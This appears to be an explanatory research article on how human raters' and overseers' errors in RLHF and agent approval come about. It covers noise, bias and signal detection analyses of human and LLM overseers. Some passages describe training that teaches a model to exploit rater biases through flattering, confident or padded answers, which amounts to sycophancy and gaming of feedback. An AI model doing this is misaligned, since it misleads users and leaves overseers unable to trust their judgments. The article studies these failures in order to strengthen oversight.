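# Human error in AI feedback: random noise, systematic bias and errors a model can exploit

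## How human judgments train AI systems, and three ways they go wrong

Companies that build chatbots and coding assistants rely on people to judge which outputs are good. Some are paid to compare answers, and developers turn their choices into training data. Others are users who click a thumbs-up, or programmers who approve a command before an AI agent (a system that acts on a computer on its own) runs it. An overseer is anyone who judges an AI system's outputs, whether to train it or to approve its work. A rater is an overseer whose judgments become training data.

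Overseers make mistakes that affect an AI system in different ways. Some mistakes are random and mostly average out over many judgments. Others are systematic, meaning that different raters err in the same direction. Some systematic mistakes are responses to features of the output that the AI system controls, so training can teach the system to produce those features and cause the mistake.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

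Human judgments train AI systems mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards outputs that people are predicted to prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps, which OpenAI made standard with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

The first step is to train the model to answer questions. A language model that has had only its initial training just continues text. When Lambert gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then moved on to senators, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of questions with good answers.

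In the second step, people compare answers. Suppose a user writes that they have the flu and that their leftover antibiotics should clear it up. The model produces two replies. Answer A says no, because a virus causes flu and antibiotics act on bacteria. Answer B says yes and tells the user to finish the packet. A rater picks one, and the recorded choice is a preference label. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

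A label holds rather little information. Many interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers commonly keep only which answer they preferred. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

Raters cannot score the enormous number of answers that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

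$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%.

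Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The procedure doesn't check whether the chosen answer was true. If raters keep picking the answer that recommends antibiotics for flu, that answer gets the higher score.

The third step trains the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of the policy: a probability distribution over possible outputs. The policy answers a large batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Developers also penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for a prompt x and an answer y as

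$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy π. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the policy towards high scores. A larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising the policy too strongly for that proxy tends to make it worse by any other measure.

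Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without further training. The starting model writes N answers to the same prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N means more optimisation pressure, because the winning score is more extreme.

RLHF no longer dominates the later stages of training as it did in early 2023. Developers now combine it with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Human preferences matter most where no such check exists. Developers also use AI models to produce preference labels, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not public.

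### Approving what an agent does

People also oversee AI systems by approving actions one at a time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for a long time asked the user before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, the company began handing most of these decisions to an automated check by default. An overseer in this position can err by approving a faulty output, called a false acceptance, or by rejecting a sound one, called a false rejection.

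Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans. The 97% approval rate doesn't show that users made any errors, since most of those commands were probably safe. To measure how often people approve something harmful, Anthropic had an outside firm run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replace one ordinary prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, and people might refuse more often when protecting their own code. But unlike the usage figures, the study measures how people respond to a command known to be dangerous.

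### What counts as an error

Calling a judgment an error requires a standard of that kind. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that outputs have an "in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even when nobody can determine it right away. An error is then a judgment that departs from that truth. The flu question meets this condition, and so does a 2,000-line program with a hidden security hole, though the rater may have no practical way of finding the hole.

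Other comparisons have no right answer. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two decent poems. If one rater prefers the first and another the second, neither has made a mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score depends on whom the developers asked and how they combined the answers. More careful raters would not solve this problem, because it is about whose values count.

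Real comparisons often mix legitimate disagreement with error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes together that reasonable annotators may disagree and that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer, though only the second is an error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) tries to separate them formally, with a model that distinguishes the set of answers a rater would stably endorse from the rater's slips in reporting them. This helps with carelessness, but when a rater stably and sincerely endorses something false, catching the error requires an outside check on the facts.

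In the flu example, answer A might be correct but curt, and answer B wrong but kind. A rater who picks B might say that they value kindness. Whether this is an error depends on what the rater was supposed to judge, and it is one if the instructions put accuracy first. From here on, the rater's task is to pick the factually correct answer.

### Bias and noise

When there is a truth to measure against, statistics can separate errors into bias and noise. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, applied this method to human judgment in the 2021 book *Noise*. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, they imagine teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team is biased. Its shots land close together but off to one side of the bullseye, so anyone could guess where the next one will go. Another team is noisy, with shots scattered around the bullseye and no lean in any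 direction.

The two combine by a simple rule. Write the error of each judgment as a constant part b, common to all the judgments, plus a part e that varies from one to the next and averages to zero. The square of the error is b² + 2be + e². Averaged over many judgments the middle term vanishes, which leaves

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Kahneman calls the second term "noise squared", where noise is the standard deviation. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he said he suspected that noise is a worse problem than bias in many situations.

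That may well be right for a court or an insurance office, where each sentence or premium stands alone, but training combines many ratings. Suppose that answer B deserves a 2 for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and that raters' scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The bias is 3, so the mean squared error of a single rating is 9 + 4 = 13. Averaging the scores of 20 independent raters cuts the variance from 4 to 0.2 but leaves the bias unchanged, so the mean squared error is 9.2. A reward model fitted to a very large number of labels does something like this averaging, and the error that remains is mostly bias.

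Noise can be divided into level, pattern and occasion noise. Level noise is the difference between raters' average scores, as when one rater is more generous than another. Pattern noise is the difference in how raters respond to particular cases, as when one is harsh on informal answers and lenient on technical ones. Occasion noise is the difference between one rater's judgments of the same case on different days. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram two ways. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies these categories to cancer treatment, gives the square of total noise as the sum of the squares of level noise and pattern noise, and counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise.

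When developers collect feedback as comparisons, level noise largely drops out, because a harsh rater marks both answers down and the difference between them stays the same. Sibony makes a similar point about staff appraisals in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, where he says people agree more on whether one colleague is better than another than on what grade either deserves. Level noise does not cancel out in an approval prompt, which shows an overseer a single action to approve or reject. A lenient overseer approves more actions, including more dangerous ones.

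Pattern noise is harder to classify, because whether it counts as noise depends on who else is judging. A rater who always marks down informal answers has a personal bias, and asking that rater again will not remove it. Across a hundred raters with different quirks, these biases average out. But if a single rater labels all the medical questions, the reward model learns that rater's quirk as part of what makes a medical answer good or bad.

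Noise is also much easier to detect than bias. If many people judge the same item, the spread of their answers measures the noise, even if nobody knows the right answer. The computer scientist Mayank Kejriwal and colleagues did this with the common-sense questions that researchers use to test AI systems, such as whether it is plausible that a dog plays volleyball. Kejriwal writes in Discover's *‘Noise’ In The Machine* that people disagreed enough for the team to attribute between 4% and 10% of a system's measured performance to noise. The spread doesn't reveal a shared bias, because raters who all have the same mistaken habit agree with each other.

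### One comparison, three errors

Back to the flu question, where answer A is correct and answer B is wrong but agrees with the user.

The first kind of error is random, as when a rater knows that antibiotics don't treat flu but misreads a line or clicks the wrong button about one time in ten. Out of a hundred such raters, about ninety choose A. The slips don't cancel completely, because A is plainly better and a slip can only take votes away from it. A therefore gets 90% of the votes when it should get nearly all. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90% share corresponds to a score difference of about 2.2 in A's favour. The reward model underestimates A's lead but still ranks the two answers correctly.

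A rater who always favours the longer answer makes a systematic error, or bias. Answer B is longer because it adds a dosing schedule, so this rater will choose it every time. If 60% of raters share the habit and the rest choose correctly, the score difference comes out at about 0.4 in favour of B, which puts the two answers in the wrong order. Another ten thousand labels from the same population would only give a more precise estimate of that wrong difference. The habit can go unnoticed for a long time because it produces a correct label whenever the correct answer is the longer one.

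In the last case, the wording of answer B changes. Early in training, it just says yes. As the policy tries out variants, some congratulate the user on a sensible plan, mention what "most doctors" do, and sound completely certain. Raters wrongly choose these versions more often, so the reward model learns to score such wording higher and the policy produces more of it. This is manipulable error, which is systematic error triggered by features of the output that the model can learn to produce. Raters might choose the wrong answer 10% of the time at the start and 30% of the time after several rounds, even though the raters haven't changed. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, as long as it is rewarded for whatever raters choose. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, is the best-known example.

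Two tests distinguish these errors. One is whether averaging many ratings removes the error. If many independent raters judge the same pair of responses, the majority settles on the correct answer when raters only make random mistakes, but not when most of them favour length or are fooled by the same confident tone.

The other test is whether raters' error rate changes as the model is trained. Experimenters who know the correct answers can show raters outputs from successive stages of training and count the mistakes at each stage. A rise suggests that the model has learned to exploit the raters' errors.

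This second test needs care because raters can make more mistakes for reasons other than exploitation. They may tire or grow careless over the weeks of the study. Mixing in outputs from the starting model would control for this, since a tired or careless rater should do worse on those too. Raters also make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality or hard to follow, and a more capable model may produce more such pairs without any manipulation. To check for this, the experimenter has to look at where the new mistakes fall. If raters are just struggling with harder material, they should wrongly reject good answers about as often as they wrongly accept bad ones. If the mistakes are concentrated in wrong answers that share a tone or format, exploitation is the more likely explanation.

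### When a fixed bias becomes exploitable

The length preference shows that the categories can overlap. Suppose that raters compare a fixed collection of answers written years ago. Their preference for longer answers corrupts a fixed share of the labels, so the error is only systematic. Then a developer trains a reward model on those labels and a policy on the reward model. Length is about the easiest thing for a language model to vary, and the policy pads its answers, including wrong ones. The same preference now misleads the raters more often, and the bias has become manipulable because the model controls the feature that triggers it.

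Best-of-N selection can have the same effect without training the policy. If the reward model overvalues length, the highest-scoring of 64 answers will tend to be a long one.

Some systematic biases never become errors a model can exploit. A rater might favour whichever answer appears on the left of the screen, but the model can't exploit this because it doesn't decide where its answer appears. The developer can shuffle the positions at random, which turns the bias into noise that averages out. No equally simple fix exists for biases towards tone or flattery, because these are part of the answer. Lambert notes that verbosity and formatting habits are easier to detect and correct in training than sycophancy, which stems from human tendencies that the instructions to raters often fail to cover.

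Even random error can become something a model exploits. If only one rater sees the flu comparison and picks the wrong answer by accident, the reward model gets one wrong label and no correct ones to offset it. This hardly matters if the data contains enough labels on similar comparisons. If such labels are sparse, the reward model may learn the mistake and repeat it every time the policy produces an answer of that kind.

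## Skill, task difficulty and trust in the machine

An overseer who approves a faulty output may not have seen anything wrong with it, or may have noticed something odd and let it go because the system is usually right and stopping it takes time. Either way, the result is a false acceptance. Teaching overseers more about the subject helps them see faults, but it won't make them act on doubts they already have.

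Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick a faint signal out of noise, separates these two problems. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who look for errors in the output of AI systems.

### Sensitivity and threshold

The theory treats an overseer's suspicion of each output as a single number. Sound outputs produce a range of numbers, because some correct answers look odd. Faulty outputs also produce a range, but their numbers are higher on average. The theory assumes that both ranges follow bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width. The overseer chooses a cut-off and rejects every output above it.

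Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. The overseer needs strong evidence of a fault before rejecting when c is positive, but only weak evidence when c is negative.

Nobody can observe the curves, but d′ and c follow from two rates that an experimenter can count. A hit is flagging a faulty output, and a false alarm is flagging a sound one. If H is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer flags and F is the share of sound outputs that the overseer flags, then

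$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The false acceptance rate is 1 − H, and the false rejection rate is F.

Take three overseers, Ana, Ben and Carla.

| Overseer | Hit rate H | False-alarm rate F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
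| Ben | 0.65 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Carla | 0.60 | 0.03 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

For Ana, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. Ben misses more faults than Ana and also rejects more sound outputs, and he could not match her by changing his threshold. Carla can tell good outputs from bad ones as well as Ana can, but she is more lenient. She hardly ever rejects a sound output but misses even more faults than Ben, so ranking by hit rate alone would put her last.

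Suppose Ana and Carla each check 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are faulty. Ana approves 40 faulty outputs and rejects 80 sound ones. Carla approves 80 faulty outputs and rejects 24 sound ones. Carla makes fewer mistakes, 104 against Ana's 120, but approves twice as many faulty outputs. Ana is the better choice if approving a faulty output is more than 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a sound one.

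There is a formula for the best threshold, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply to people checking AI-assisted work. Leaving aside any separate reward for correct decisions, an overseer should reject an output when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false rejection}}{\text{cost of a false acceptance}}$$

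When the bell curves have equal width, the best threshold is c = ln(β*)/d′. In the example, sound outputs outnumber faulty ones four to one. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best threshold for someone with Ana's sensitivity is 0.65, which is closer to Carla's threshold than to Ana's. If missing a fault is ten times as harmful as rejecting a sound output, the best threshold drops to −0.43, and both Ana and Carla are too lenient. Peh and colleagues define over-reliance on AI as a threshold too lenient for the stakes.

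Leniency cancels out when a rater compares two answers, so only sensitivity affects the choice. If one answer is sound and the other faulty, the theory predicts that the rater will pick the sound one with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a proportion. That gives 93% for both Ana and Carla, and 77% for Ben.

In Anthropic's coding study, only 13.6% of testers refused the dangerous command. The rest may have failed to recognise the danger, or they may have been approving almost everything. To distinguish these explanations, we need both this hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which is how often the same people refuse safe commands on the same kind of task.

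### Why people who can't check make the same mistakes

Sensitivity (d′) depends on both the overseer and the task. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an overseer can spot a problem only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Sensitivity may therefore be close to zero for a security expert who sees only an agent's summary of its code and so has no cue, and also for a beginner who sees the faulty line but can't interpret it.

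People sometimes do barely better than chance. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten sets of human judgments, including one where online workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without help, the workers were right 51.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the easier task of judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people scored 88%.

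People who can't check an answer often make systematic mistakes rather than random ones, because they judge it by qualities they can assess, such as how fluent, confident or long it is.

One test question in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) asks which of two sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, an artificial language. The sentences are identical except that one contains the word *klaku* and the other *krixa*. OpenAI's GPT-4 worked through the sentence phrase by phrase, said that one word means "cry" and the other "scream", and chose accordingly. Its explanation was orderly and confident, but it would have read just as well with the two meanings swapped, so someone who knows no Lojban couldn't tell from it whether the answer was right.

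A small model shows what follows for training. Let x be how suspicious an output looks to a rater:

$$x = w\,t - k\,s + e$$

Here t is 1 for a faulty output and 0 for a sound one, s is how polished the output is, and e is random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The weight w reflects the rater's skill, and k reflects how much polish reassures them. If all faulty outputs are more polished than sound ones by Δ, the rater's sensitivity is d′ = w − kΔ.

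If k is 0.5 and Δ is 1, an expert with w = 2 still has a d′ of 1.5, but a non-expert with w = 0.3 has a d′ of −0.2 and finds sound outputs slightly more suspicious than faulty ones. Comparing one of each, this non-expert prefers the faulty output 56% of the time, which looks almost like guessing. Averaging the impressions of a hundred such raters shrinks the random error tenfold but leaves the reassurance from polish unchanged, so the group prefers the faulty output 92% of the time.

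The numbers are invented, and polish isn't always misleading. When careful authors write both better and more accurately, Δ is negative and the non-expert does well to rely on style. But the non-expert can't tell when this stops being true, for example because training has made the wrong answers more polished too.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

An overseer who can't judge the content may also rely on the machine's reputation. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest.

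Some trust in the machine is reasonable, and the formula for the best threshold shows how much that trust affects the share of faults a person catches. Suppose Ana wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed faults and false alarms equally. If she believes that a quarter of the outputs are faulty, her best threshold is about 0.5 and she catches 71% of the faults. If she believes that only one in twenty is faulty, her best threshold rises to 1.4 and she catches 37%, even though she is just as able to tell faulty outputs from sound ones.

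Ben, with half her sensitivity, goes from catching 31% of the faults to catching 1%. Weak evidence rarely outweighs a strong expectation, so trust causes the largest proportional drop in detection among the overseers who are worst at checking. If Ben is right that faults are rare, he is still making as few mistakes overall as he can. His trust becomes automation bias when it exceeds what the system's record on this kind of task warrants.

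Confirmation bias can lower an overseer's sensitivity as well as move their threshold. An overseer who expects an answer to be right may look for support, find some, and never come across the evidence that it is wrong.

### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of people who knew that a model was right most of the time, but not always. For Study 1, they recruited 192 people online. Each person answered four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. Participants first gave a probability for each answer on their own. Then they questioned GPT-3.5, without access to the web, and revised their probabilities. The researchers had put the questions to the model beforehand and arranged them so that it was right on exactly three of each person's four.

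Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers. On average, they moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, but they moved further when it was right. Their log-odds in its favour rose by 1.51 when it was right, which would take someone from 50% to 82% confidence, and by 0.80 when it was wrong, which would take the same person to 69%.

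The published figures allow a rough estimate of sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c). Each participant faced one question on which the model's answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, a hit rate of 37.5%. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants abandoned a correct answer about 18% of the time. These rates put both d′ and c at about 0.6, so participants discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers and leaned towards the model.

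By the formula above, someone with a d′ of 0.6 who checks a model that is right three times in four makes the fewest mistakes at a threshold of about 1.8. That person overrules the model about 3% of the time and scores barely above 75%. The participants would therefore have maximised their accuracy by almost always accepting the model's answer, rather than by being more suspicious of it. For this reason, Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any method of oversight with plain deference to the model.

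In 20 of the 72 conversations where people overcame a wrong answer from GPT-3.5, the model had switched to the correct answer and argued for it. In 40, the participant had drawn contradictions out of the model, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. Looking for contradictions is a good strategy against a model that makes up inconsistent claims from one message to the next, but it would do little against one that is consistently wrong or conceals its errors well.

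Before the conversation, half of the participants read two short arguments written by the model, one for each answer. They moved towards the model's preferred answer by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the others. They were also more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong, but this result comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. The study found no significant gain in accuracy overall. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference.

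With seven minutes per question and no web access, people had little chance to check anything. For Study 2, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, paid them $17.50 a question, and had them answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read a reasoned answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. One group also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

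The group with the guiding questions finished at 73% and the group without them at 74%, a difference well within chance. Experts judged that only about 40% of the guiding questions were likely to help. More worryingly, participants' research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when that answer was wrong. A later wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer, showed the same pattern.

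Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since participants may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, whether or not it settled the question. That is plausible, but the study doesn't rule out question difficulty as the cause. The questions GPT-4 got wrong were probably harder than average, and someone searching honestly with no prior view might also have found more support for the wrong answer. Testing this would require participants to research the same questions without seeing any answer first.

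The study included ten people who worked without AI help, and they scored 73% on average, so reading GPT-4's answer seems to have added almost nothing to what people could find out themselves. But individual scores varied more without AI help. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points in this group, against 4 to 6 in the other two. Ten people is a very small group, but this difference in spread is what we would expect if the model's answer pulled strong and weak researchers towards the same conclusions. That would also turn their separate errors into a shared bias.

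These results contrast with a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on exam-style factual questions, participants who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in the others. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy does better than the person or the model alone when each can answer questions the other can't, but it loses that advantage when the model can answer every question the person can.

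Conversation length is weak evidence for this, since people also talk longer about hard questions and get more of them wrong. The same analysis found no such pattern on a reading-comprehension task. But the suggestion matters for oversight even if it explains only part of the gain, because someone following this strategy never has to detect an error in the model's reasoning.

Both Recchia studies used models from 2023, which are far weaker than current ones, so the exact percentages won't carry over. People who defer to a better model will be right more often, and its wrong answers probably contain fewer noticeable contradictions. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, adds that the null results apply only to the simple methods tested and provide little evidence about whether better methods would work.

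### When accuracy hides a change in threshold

In the Recchia studies, low sensitivity and trust in the model are hard to separate. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, designed an experiment to examine the threshold separately. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present, a task with many misleading clues. A control group worked alone. Three groups got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these groups got only the recommendation, another also got an explanation, and the third also got tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

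The groups differed significantly in their thresholds, but not in overall accuracy or sensitivity. Benk and Miller count detecting a theme that is there as a hit, so a low threshold (c) in their study means saying yes on little evidence. The control group was cautious, with a c of about 1.2. A bare recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. In the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation, c was 0.09 lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

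Ana and Carla show how this can happen. Ana got 88% of her judgments right and Carla 90%, but one of them let through twice as many faults as the other. An evaluation that measures only accuracy would miss the difference. In Benk and Miller's study, people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but knowledge had no effect on the threshold. Expertise may therefore protect people less from the influence of a recommendation than one would hope. The participants were members of the public, so it would be worth repeating the test with professionals. The study also measures how readily people say that a theme is present, which isn't quite the same as how readily they approve what an AI has done.

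Berger and colleagues found that people were too suspicious of an AI's advice, which looks like the opposite of automation bias. The AI was right 77% of the time across their ten datasets, some of which involved doctors looking for skin cancer and colon lesions. When a person's own judgment conflicted with correct advice, the person adopted the advice only 34% of the time. When the advice was wrong, they rejected it 80% of the time. If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting correct advice as a false alarm, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 66%, which gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about −0.6.

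The two sets of results are not quite comparable, because Berger's figures cover only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. But the contrast makes some sense, since a dermatologist who has already made a diagnosis has more reason to stick with their own answer than someone guessing at Lojban grammar. People don't always defer to machines. Sensitivity is low in both sets of results, meaning that people are bad at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, whether they lean towards it or away from it.

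Developers increasingly use language models as overseers, and the models' thresholds also shift. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Some recommendations came with a procedural trace, an account of the steps the recommending system had supposedly taken. The traces ranged from a four-step summary to a detailed walkthrough that included a supposed double-check of the requirement the recommendation violated. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same throughout.

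Confident accounts of careful checking led the overseer models to reject many more sound recommendations, although the usual worry is that such accounts make an overseer less careful. The models still caught 99% to 100% of the faulty recommendations. When the evidence did not show which restaurant each review was about, false alarms rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with a detailed one, and the response criterion c fell from −0.94 to about −1.6. Overall accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%. False alarms rose from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next but barely changed for two Anthropic models.

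The false alarms occurred partly because the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review described, which was its stated reason in about 60% of them. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated that reason, but in the three susceptible models false alarms still rose as the traces grew more detailed. These models seem to have tried to confirm every claim in the trace, and to have rejected sound recommendations when a review didn't confirm one.

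Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces changed the threshold and left sensitivity unchanged. The evidence that only the threshold changed is weaker than it looks, because hit rates this close to 100% make d′ hard to measure. At exactly 100%, z is infinite, and the usual fix is to add half a hit to the count and one to the total. The reported d′ of 2.7 with detailed traces depends on that correction, but false alarms also rose sharply, and that result doesn't depend on it. A review exposing the fault was always on the screen, which made detection easy, so the experiment can't show how well a misleading trace would conceal a subtler error. It also included no human overseers, so it doesn't show that people would become more suspicious too.

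### What the theory leaves out

Signal detection theory sorts outputs into sound and faulty, and responses into accept and reject. But real outputs can have several faults at once. An overseer who rejects a program because of a misspelt comment, without noticing its security hole, still scores a hit. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues checked their overseers' reasons, and found that in 98% of hits the overseer had named the requirement that the recommendation violated. In practice, overseers can also ask for a revision or pass the case to someone else.

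The assumption about the bell curves can matter more. Suppose that half of all faulty outputs contain a blatant error that everyone catches, and the other half look exactly like sound ones. An overseer who flags 3% of sound outputs will flag all of the blatant cases and 3% of the others, for a hit rate of 51.5% and a d′ of 1.9. If the same overseer becomes stricter and flags 30% of sound outputs, the hit rate rises to 65%, but d′, the measure of sensitivity, falls by about half to 0.9, even though the overseer's ability hasn't changed. Code is a plausible example, because some bugs stop a program from running and others are invisible until someone exploits them. An experimenter can check for this by measuring the same people at several thresholds, for instance by asking them to rate their confidence in each judgment.

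Computing a hit rate requires knowing which outputs were faulty. For unfair outputs, as Langer and colleagues point out, someone must first decide what counts as unfair. For factual questions, researchers can have experts verify the answers, as Recchia and colleagues did, or plant the errors themselves. Peh and colleagues had a program insert errors into a language model's replies because the model refused when instructed to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials. Planted errors are limited to those someone thought of planting, so an overseer may catch nearly all of them and still miss the errors that a capable model makes on its own. Where no expert can verify the model's work, nobody will be able to count the missed errors.

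## Fatigue, stress and long runs of correct work

An overseer's sensitivity and threshold can both change within an hour. People who are tired, stressed or used to seeing good work tend to make more mistakes, and the kind of mistake depends on whether their sensitivity, their threshold or both have changed.

An overseer may lapse, meaning they answer without really looking. They may keep looking but get worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. They may start to need more evidence before rejecting an output, and so approve more often. Or they may start to value different qualities in an answer, such as warmth over accuracy.

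### How each change shows up in the errors

Ana, the careful overseer from the signal detection example, rejects 80% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones when she is rested. The table shows how some hypothetical changes would affect her performance. The last column gives the chance that she picks the sound answer when comparing it with a faulty one.

| Ana's condition | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Picks the sound answer of two |
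|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80% | 10% | 93% |
| Clicks at random one time in five | 74% | 18% | 85% |
| Approves one output in five unread | 64% | 8% | does not apply |
| Sensitivity drops to Ben's | 62% | 23% | 77% |
| Threshold rises to Carla's | 60% | 3% | 93% |

Random clicks add both false acceptances and false rejections. In preference labels they are random error, and pooling many labels removes most of it. But when someone is approving an agent's actions, the easy response is to approve, so lapses are rarely random and almost always become false acceptances.

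Lower sensitivity also produces both kinds of mistake. Whether they average out depends on what the tired overseer relies on instead of careful checking. An expert who stops checking the content may still favor fluent, confident writing, and would then make the same systematic errors as a non-expert.

A drift towards approving produces false acceptances and reduces false rejections. It does no harm to comparisons, where leniency cancels out.

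A change in values doesn't fit in the table, because Ana may be reading as carefully as ever. In the flu example, she might see that answer B is wrong and choose it anyway because it is kinder. That is a systematic error, and pooling labels won't remove it if the same working conditions change many raters' values in the same way.

An experimenter can tell these changes apart by planting both obvious and subtle faults. Overseers whose attention lapses miss obvious faults about as often as subtle ones, while those who lose sensitivity miss mostly subtle ones. A change in values would cause errors only on particular topics.

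### Watching for something that rarely happens

Research on tired observers began with radar. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen watching airborne radar missed German submarines. In his two-hour task, detection declined most markedly after 30 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Later researchers found that it can begin within five minutes if the task is demanding enough, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

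The decline in people's ability to detect faults over a long watch seems to have more than one cause. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the first 75 years of research on this decline, describes the psychologist Michael Posner's distinction between fast tasks, where observers lose sensitivity, and slow ones, where they stay sensitive but want more evidence before they report anything. If this carries over to AI oversight, a rater who labels a new item every few seconds should become worse at seeing faults, and an engineer who hears from an agent twice an hour should become more lenient.

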